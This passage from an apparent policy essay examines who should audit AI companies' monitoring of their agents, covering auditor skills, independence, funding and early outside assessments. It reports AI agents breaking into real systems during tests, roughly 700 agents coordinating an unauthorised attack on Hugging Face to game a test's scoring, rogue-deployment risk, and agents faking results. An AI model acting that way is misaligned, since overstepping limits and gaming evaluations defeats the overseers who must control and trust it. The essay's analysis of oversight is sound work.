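| Security engineering | Some | Strong at Irregular | Strong at firms that test security | Strong |
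| Statistics | Strong | Strong | Some, mainly sampling | Strong |
| Controls and evidence | Little | Little | Strong | Little |
| Interviewing | Some | Little | Strong | Some |

### Small evaluators, large companies

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because donors may pay their commitments over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and it lists 25 people as technical staff. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*.

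The leading AI companies employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, nearly three times the funding METR secured in its best six months. Only part of the investment will pay for outside evaluation. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 70 times METR's six-month total, but Goodfire turned it down.

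Evaluators send small teams into AI companies. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026, according to CNA. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. METR has six researchers with access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team of six to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest goes unexamined.

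Apollo's assignment amounts to 24 person-months of work to assess four claims at one company. Doing the same at all six companies that signed the Accord would take 144 person-months. Keeping six people at each company permanently would take 36 people, which is more than METR's whole technical staff. Krell is right that teams of this size can't cover everything a company does, but they can still do a well-chosen test properly. For example, a handful of specialists can design and plant 60 harmful runs. They need to state clearly in their reports which areas they didn't examine.

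Commentators disagree about whether there is a shortage of talent. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that evaluators, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that what's missing is a system that requires and rewards independent checks. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for such a system. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

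Both can be right, because every skill in the table exists somewhere, but Freedman himself told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Steady demand could bring in more people over several years, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and other academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills. These new auditors will come too late for the six companies that are all supposed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026.

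### Mixed teams and the signature

Desai argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance, so she benefits if companies think every audit needs a firm like hers. But her argument also applies to accountants who want to do the work alone, and the comparison above supports it.

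A mixed team is the obvious choice. For example, an accounting firm could check the logs and interview the reviewers, Apollo could design the planted attacks, and a security firm could try to disable the monitor. Brundage and colleagues expect such arrangements to be common for some time, with specialists working as subcontractors or in a consortium. They want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. If the company hires its security testers separately, the lead auditor should still see their findings, so that the two jobs leave no gaps between them.

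The remaining problem is who should sign the opinion. Suppose Apollo designs 60 planted attacks, the monitor flags 57 of them, and the accounting firm reports that the monitor operated effectively. Six months later, the attacks turn out to have been far easier to spot than real sabotage. The accounting firm signed the opinion, even though the flaw was in Apollo's test design.

When financial auditors rely on an actuary to value a pension scheme, they have to assess the actuary's competence and methods, and they remain responsible for their own audit opinion. This works because auditors know enough about pensions to notice an implausible assumption. An accountant who has never read an AI agent's transcript lacks the knowledge to challenge a set of attacks planted to test the monitoring.

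Brundage and colleagues note that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They see this as a further reason to have lead auditors sign their findings, and cite evidence that requiring signatures improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives lead auditors a reason to ask harder questions, but they still need the expertise to know what to ask.

The technical evaluator could sign instead. It would understand the tests, but a non-profit with 50 employees would struggle to defend a lawsuit over its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who face liability out of proportion to their fees may refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, where outsiders most need an audit. They propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, designed so that someone is still liable when an audit misses a harm.

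Another option is for each firm to sign off on only its own part of the audit, roughly as AIUC and its audit partners do with certificates and reports. No firm is then responsible for questions that span the parts, such as whether the monitor flagged the attacks that got past the agent's defences.

A single signature on the whole opinion is better for readers, provided the signing firm employs at least one person who could have designed the technical tests. Few organisations could meet that condition today. The report should also name whoever designed the tests. The Accord doesn't mention signatures.

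### When the evaluator makes the mistake

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during tests run by Irregular, a firm that stages cyberattacks. Irregular considers the cases a single issue and told all four companies about it in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The companies disclosed their cases separately, with Google last.

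Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to a total of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

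Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds a second cause. In one exercise, a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from an invented company. The engineers who chose the company's name normally check that it isn't taken, but this time they missed a little-known website with the same name. The machines also had internet access by mistake, so a few models attacked the real site.

The two companies also describe the models' behaviour differently. Irregular says that the models mistook the real site for part of the exercise. Anthropic says that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on even though its reasoning indicated that it had recognised the systems were real. An auditor would need to read the transcripts to tell whether a model was confused or ignored a boundary, because a better test environment would fix only the confusion.

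Neither explanation settles who should have checked the connection before the tests started. Freedman and Hadfield blame a contractor's accident, but Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests that both sides contributed. Anthropic could also have looked at the records sooner. Its earliest incident dates from April, but it found the incidents only after OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure in July prompted a search.

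Irregular gives good reasons why the incidents were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking exercise are normally full of suspicious activity. A reviewer who read 3,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 12% chance of including any of the six affected runs.

A simpler control would have worked better than reading logs. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security firm, told SC Media that test networks should block outside connections by default and record every attempt. A connection to a real website would then stand out, even if the rest of the log also looked suspicious. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, but the company could still approve specific sites in advance and block the rest.

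Haste probably makes mistakes like these more likely. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish an evaluation involving thousands of simulations. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

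Irregular says it will document each test's set-up with its customers, recheck invented names before every run, review more of the models' actions by hand and create an internal team to challenge its assumptions. These plans are sensible, but outsiders can't check them. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who objected that Irregular gave no dates for the fixes, named nobody responsible for them and set no criteria for verifying them. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company declined to say whether the problem affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Constantin, it had already told Google. Irregular says it timed its own report to respect its customers' disclosure processes. A contractor may owe its customers that, but an auditor that also reports to the public would need different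 terms.

Non-profits make mistakes too. In March 2026, an attacker stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models and used about $600,000 in computing credits over three weeks. METR (2026) explains that its staff were accustomed to heavy use and odd error messages, that its dashboard didn't show them all the relevant requests, and that nothing capped the spending because the credits were free. In May, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some sensitive model outputs, and learned of it from an independent security researcher. It believes that no attacker got sensitive data in either case.

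METR, which tests other organisations' monitoring, failed to notice three weeks of theft in its own systems. To its credit, it published the causes and the changes it made, including a new security lead, wider logging and alerts for unusual use of its keys. It also has a SOC 2 Type 1 report, but that covers only the design of its controls on one date.

Evaluators therefore need the same kind of checks they look for in AI companies. Someone who didn't build a test environment should try to break out of it before a model is run there. Before the evaluator publishes a conclusion, a colleague who didn't work on the evaluation should review the evidence, as US rules require for audits of listed companies.

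### How to certify competence

Evaluators can check their own work, but companies choosing an auditor and readers of the auditor's report need outside evidence that the auditor is competent. That evidence could come from certifying individual auditors, accrediting the auditing organisation or examining finished audits.

Academics and industry figures founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in 2023 to write a code of conduct for AI auditors, then develop training and eventually a certificate, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). Shea Brown, one of the founders, complained that everybody was talking about standards and overlooking the people who would have to do the audits. Frontier AI auditing still had no established qualification in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended that the field create an accreditation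 programme. In November, Desai was still calling for minimum qualifications.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and endorsements in specialities such as alignment, control or cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. An exam for the control endorsement could give candidates 100 transcripts, 20 of them harmful, and count how many of the 20 they recognised. Auditors would have to retake it fairly often, because someone who can recognise harmful behaviour in last year's agents may miss it in this year's.

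Accreditation attests to an organisation's competence, as a certificate does to a person's. An accreditation body examines an assessment firm's staff, methods and records, and may watch the firm at work. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. Nothing similar exists for audits of monitoring, though an accreditation body could start from ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for test laboratories, which requires laboratories to validate their methods and compare their results with those of other laboratories. Accreditation might have shown that Irregular had no reliable procedure for checking network access. But if the procedure was sound and somebody skipped it in April, an earlier visit would not have revealed the problem.

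Only a review of finished audits can show whether an accredited firm did a particular job well. In peer review, one firm examines another's work, which is quick to organise but can be too friendly. The largest US accounting firms used to review each other. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte. PCAOB inspectors have since taken over these reviews for audits of listed companies. AI evaluators would find it even harder to review each other independently, because there are few of them and they often work together.

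An inspector could give a second team the same access and have it repeat part of the audit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. If the first team found 12 harmful runs in a set of 500 transcripts and the second found 30, readers would see how far the teams disagreed, which no certificate could show them. But the inspector would have to recruit people able to do this work from the same few dozen organisations.

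## What makes an auditor independent of the company?

An auditor is independent if it can report a failure without losing something the company controls. This could be payment, access to the company's models, an invitation to do another audit, or the chance for the auditor's staff to work at the company. A company can therefore have a lot of influence over the report even if it pays the auditor nothing.

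### Fees, other business and shares

A security firm that earns $2 million of its $10 million revenue from auditing one AI company could lose a fifth of its income if it writes a damning report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor in this position has to wonder whether its business will "dry up". Anthropic pays for the evaluators that Accenture is embedding there. It justified this by citing the urgency of the work, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

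An auditor can earn more from its other business with a company than from the audit. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen stood to lose about twice the audit fee if it upset Enron. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint group to help Accenture's clients use Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. That work could easily be worth more to Accenture than its fee for evaluating Anthropic.

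An auditor who owns shares in the company loses money if a bad report lowers their value. Ownership can also create a bias against the company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so a competitor of OpenAI owns part of a firm that now assesses OpenAI's models. A possible takeover has the opposite effect, because owners who hope to sell to a company have a reason to keep it happy. (Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI's interest down, which suggests that this motive was weak.)

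### Unpaid but still dependent

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text they charge for. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt more than one assessment. METR could buy tokens for public models, but no company sells access to the training records of unreleased models.

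METR's list of model evaluations shows how much evaluators depend on the developer's consent. Twelve of the 15 reports cover evaluations done in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights are public, so METR could run them without the developer's permission. An auditor of monitoring can't do this, because the logs exist only inside the company.

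An auditor that hopes for future access also depends on the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assignment for which Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides workspace. The two organisations intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore have to write a report on OpenAI while asking OpenAI for better terms.

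Some evaluators apparently feel this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says they tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She didn't name them, so nobody can check what they left out. OpenAI signed up METR for more work in November even though METR's investigation had revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack. An embarrassing report needn't end an evaluator's access, but published reports can't show what other evaluators chose not to write.

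OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It has a legitimate reason to screen people who will see its secrets, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to this and to OpenAI's control over which staff the assessors may meet. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Transluce's main protection is that it will publish what further access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It could also publish which of its staff OpenAI rejected, with their consent.

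### Staff moves, earlier work and the final text

An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to go easy on the company, even if their present employer takes no money from it. One who has just left OpenAI may be assessing friends' work and may still own shares in the company. But these moves also spread knowledge. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning when Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI. A permanent ban on such moves would deprive companies of staff who understand outside scrutiny, and it would deprive evaluators of staff who know where to look for problems.

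A cooling-off period is a compromise that makes people wait before they move between company and auditor, or before they help audit their old employer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. How much a cooling-off period helps depends on its length and whom it covers. A month would deter almost nobody, while five years might discourage skilled people from becoming evaluators. Disclosure is easier to arrange, but it only warns readers about a conflict without removing it.

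An assessor may also be reluctant to find fault with its own earlier work. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the pilot builds on joint projects in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. The conflict is mild because Apollo was looking for weaknesses in those methods. It would be much worse if Apollo had designed one of OpenAI's monitors and then audited it.

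Finally, an evaluator with no other ties to a company isn't independent if the company can rewrite its conclusions. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

### The minimum conditions in the open letter

On 18 September 2026, six days after Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on embedded evaluation. The signatories, who include the physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set five minimum conditions. The table compares these with the terms Transluce later accepted.

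| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators control their text and disclose conflicts. AI companies don't own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on the findings | No payment; editorial control, subject to redactions |
| Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, which may report where they disagree | OpenAI chose four organisations, mostly for different questions |
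| Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak to the board without a filter | Transluce can go directly to the board's safety committee, which also receives the unredacted report |
| Companies don't retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive them | Transluce lists no term on retaliation |
| Access matches that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |

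Several signatories run evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in companies needing evaluators and giving them better access. But the first condition would cost some evaluators money. Taken literally, it appears to rule out Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic, and it would exclude any accounting firm with a large consulting contract at the company. With so few qualified auditors, a strict ban could leave a company with almost nobody to hire. A more practical rule for the first year or two might allow small contracts if the auditor publishes their value, and prohibit any worth more than the audit.

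The fourth condition is the hardest for companies to meet by themselves. A company can promise not to sue an evaluator, but it can't credibly promise to keep hiring one whose report it disliked, so someone else has to control the evaluator's funding.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

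Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they "could be next". Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

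OpenAI gave a very different account, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond anything in the open letter the three had published. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and said it was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

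OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Mowshowitz observes that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's track record, but that doesn't show what happened this time. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors the following month.

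Even if everything OpenAI says about the case is true, cautious employees will now tell auditors less. They have seen a colleague lose his job after months of talking to METR, and the company has not publicly explained which disclosure it considered improper.

The November arrangements make the rules clearer but stricter. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

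Requiring confirmation guards against rumours, and an employee who follows a written rule is safer than one who has to guess. But if an engineer who isn't on the list wants to report that a manager switched off a monitor to meet a deadline, OpenAI will hear about the conversation before the engineer can explain what happened. An auditor needs a confidential channel for such reports, even if it then has to confirm them from the logs. The board's safety committee, rather than management, should also review any dismissal that involves contact with an assessor.

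### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported the results to the state regulator, which could order a plant to close.

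Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old arrangement for the two years of the experiment. In the other group:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor's money came from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper audit.
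- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't.

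Some firms audited plants in both groups, and they reported more honestly under the new system. This suggests that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest auditors, caused the dishonest reporting.

Plants in the group with the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would take a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. This is a modest improvement, but the experiment changed only how auditors got their work and pay. Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state.

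The experiment tested all four changes together, so it doesn't show that a central pool would work without the rechecks. Anyone who cites it to support pooled funding for AI audits should also budget for a second team of engineers to do the rechecks.

Other differences limit how far the results carry over. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and expect a similar reading, whereas a monitor's detection rate depends on which attacks the tester chooses. A second team could still reread the same transcripts or repeat the same attacks. Random assignment works less well with six companies and a few dozen evaluators than with hundreds of plants. If only three auditors are competent to examine a company, it can stay on good terms with all three. The law required Gujarat's plants to be audited, but an AI company can refuse to let an evaluator in.

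The auditors' motives differ too. Gujarat's auditors competed for fees so low that many could hardly have afforded to measure properly. METR takes no fee and depends on its reputation for rigour, so it has much less reason to invent a result. It is more likely to leave out a criticism or avoid asking for a sensitive log than to do that. Rechecking the figures in its report would not reveal either omission.

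The researchers were suspicious of readings just under the limit, and the same check would be easy to apply to audits of AI monitoring. If a standard required monitors to catch 80% of planted attacks, and most companies' auditors reported catch rates between 80 and 82%, an inspector should be just as suspicious.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies worked under nearly the opposite incentives. Banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate how likely investors were to get their money back. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one that offered the best rating, so an agency that insisted on a lower rating lost the fee.

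In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage securities each working day. Rating agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received a triple-A from Moody's that year, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Fees were one cause. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, so an honest analyst could have given the same wrong ratings. But an agency that improved its model and gave lower ratings as a result would have lost business to one that didn't.

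AI companies could shop for auditors in the same way. A company might ask three firms how they would test its monitor, then choose the one that proposed the easiest attacks. The open letter's ban on payment that depends on findings wouldn't prevent this, because the company chooses before there are any findings. It would help if companies had to disclose every firm they approached and the tests each one proposed.

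In 2010, the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign agencies to these securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and customers still choose their own agencies.

### A market of licensed verifiers

The main proposal for combining private auditors with public authority comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments should decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve, and license private regulators to make sure they do. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for clients, but would lose their licences if they failed to deliver the outcomes.

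For example, a government might require that a company catch nearly all attempts by its agents to enter other organisations' computers. One private regulator might plant test attacks, and another might run its own live monitor on the company's servers. If the second method worked better, other regulators could copy it without waiting for a new law. Private firms can also pay higher salaries than most government agencies can.

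Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, proposes a similar system of "independent verification organisations". Participation would be voluntary, and AI companies that took part would gain some protection from legal liability. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that a licence wouldn't stop verifiers from being lenient with their clients, since the credit rating agencies had government approval too. He expects verifiers to apply the minimum rules the government allows and compete on speed and cost, because a stricter verifier would lose its clients. Fathom also leaves out an important part of Hadfield and Clark's plan, the private regulator's power to impose real penalties on a company without losing it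 as a client.

Scholl also doubts that governments would punish bad verifiers severely enough. He cites the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who paid a fine of $745,000. Suppose a strict report would cost a verifier $1 million in future profit from a client. A lenient report has a 5% chance of leading to a fine like that, so its expected cost is

0.05 × $745,000 = $37,250

In this example, only a penalty above $20 million would make leniency unprofitable. Losing the licence might be a large enough penalty, and so might losing every other client, as Arthur Andersen did after Enron. But Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying big accounting firms because so few are left. With only a handful of qualified AI auditors, a government would be even more reluctant to ban one.

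Customers don't necessarily correct this problem. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because they could lose the building in a fire. A business buying access to an AI model may care less about strict verification, since most of the harm from a rogue agent could fall on other people. It may see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer spends its time on useful features.

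Defenders of a licensed market can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that companies already choose and pay their auditors under the Accord. Those auditors have no licence to lose, so adding one would give them at least one reason to be strict. Scholl's criticism is more convincing when a certificate also reduces the company's liability. The company will then pay more for an easy certificate, and victims may find it harder to recover their losses. A government could avoid much of this danger by licensing verifiers without giving their clients any protection in court.

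Scholl considers random assignment as a remedy, but argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. Gujarat's second year suggests a way round this, because auditors there couldn't attract clients by being lenient but could earn more by being accurate. A public body could assign more AI audits to verifiers whose test results a second team had reproduced. This would still reward better methods, provided the second team was good enough to recognise them.

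### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

| Who chooses and pays | What this fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The company's management | Little, though it is quick and managers know which skills the job needs | The auditor depends on the people whose work it examines |
| An independent committee of the board | Managers can't replace a critical auditor by themselves | The money still comes from the company, whose success the directors also want |
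| A pool or levy, with an outside body choosing | A company can't punish the auditor by cutting its fee | The company may still refuse access, and it may try to influence whoever runs the pool |
| A government body | With legal powers, it can insist on access and keep the auditor in place | Political pressure, slow hiring and a shortage of technical staff |

The Accord doesn't specify who in the company should hire the auditor. The board committee is the best choice available for now, because each company has to create one anyway. The committee should also have to approve any decision to end the audit early, because otherwise managers could dismiss the auditor it hired.

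A pool would be better in the long run, and the cost would be small for these companies. If each of the six paid $10 million a year, the pool would have $60 million, almost as much as METR raised in its record six months. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that governments should contribute too. She also thinks evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their work, which would give evaluators a reason to care about their colleagues' opinion as well as the company's.

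If one company provided half the money in a voluntary pool and could leave each year, the evaluators would have good reason to avoid upsetting it. Companies would need to commit several years' funding in advance, or the government would have to collect it as a levy. The companies also shouldn't run the pool through their own trade association, because they would then be choosing their auditors as a group.

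Even if a pool guarantees an auditor's pay, the auditor could spend four months waiting for the company's permission to see its logs. The pool should pay only for audits where the company has agreed in writing to give access before it learns which auditor it will get. The company could object to one auditor for security reasons, but it should have to explain the objection to the body that runs the pool.

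## What have outside assessors examined so far?

Before 2026, outside assessors mostly tested the models themselves, often shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of outside work: tests of dangerous capabilities, reviews of the company's own test methods, and sessions in which experts tried out a model in their field. A virologist's finding that a model gives poor laboratory advice, for example, doesn't show whether the company would notice an agent misusing a password. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In 2026, a few assessors began to look inside the companies.

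### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published a report on how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents for their own work from 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed each company's internal use as a whole rather than a single model, so it can repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a model release.

The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast each company was progressing. METR tested these models and public ones, and read the companies' published safety documents. It also used the results of the exercise in which one of its researchers tried to defeat Anthropic's monitors. An Anthropic employee had suggested that exercise separately, and METR hoped to arrange similar ones at other companies. The exercise gave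 METR first-hand evidence about Anthropic's monitoring, but METR seems to have relied mainly on what the other three companies told it about theirs.

METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. For example, an agent that starts copies of itself on spare machines in the company's data centre would need the skill to do it (means), some tendency to try, perhaps because more copies would help it finish a task (motive), and safeguards weak enough to let it succeed (opportunity).

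METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one highly robust, so a company that looked for it could probably have shut it down. METR expected this to change considerably within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its conclusion is about what agents could have done, not whether any of them did it.

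METR has called this pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. That may well be true, but there have been few others, and METR is open about the pilot's weaknesses. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without the public finding out. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and a company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to leave.

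METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the public conclusion could read much the same even if three of them had good monitoring and the fourth had almost none. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It says its work depends on good relations with the companies and this affected its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

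### The Hugging Face investigation

Less than six weeks after METR's report came out, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract. They had two days at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones, the company later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

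*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged that another agent was acting maliciously. A monitor that looked for agents objecting to other agents' conduct might have uncovered the attack from that agent's transcript alone.

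Wijk and colleagues state that the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. Three people couldn't read all the records themselves. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, while three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, and they also had the agents' transcripts to examine.

They therefore had AI agents do much of the reading. According to Mother Jones, the report acknowledges that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. He also said researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

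These problems affect some findings more than others. Ordinary software can count messages, so the figure of 70,000 should be fairly reliable. The conclusion about why hundreds of agents joined the attack depends on reading their reasoning correctly, and an AI summary that sounds certain but is wrong could seriously distort it. Future investigators could check a random sample of summaries by hand and publish the error rate. If they found serious errors in 6 of 60 summaries, the true rate would probably lie between about 4 and 21%.

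OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything. A reader of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. The board has legal powers, so it doesn't need an airline's invitation.

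METR later proposed that independent researchers should lead or review the investigation of every serious incident. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. They could then rerun the test with a different description of the scoring and see whether the agents still attacked. The result would be much better evidence of a motive than an AI summary of old messages.

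### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

One researcher each from METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's monitoring directly from 21 July to 11 August. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA reports that they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

Two outside researchers found several weaknesses at OpenAI that could have let agents act without proper monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers did not verify OpenAI's later fixes. A short return visit would have been enough to check them, and future agreements should include one.

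### OpenAI's November pilots

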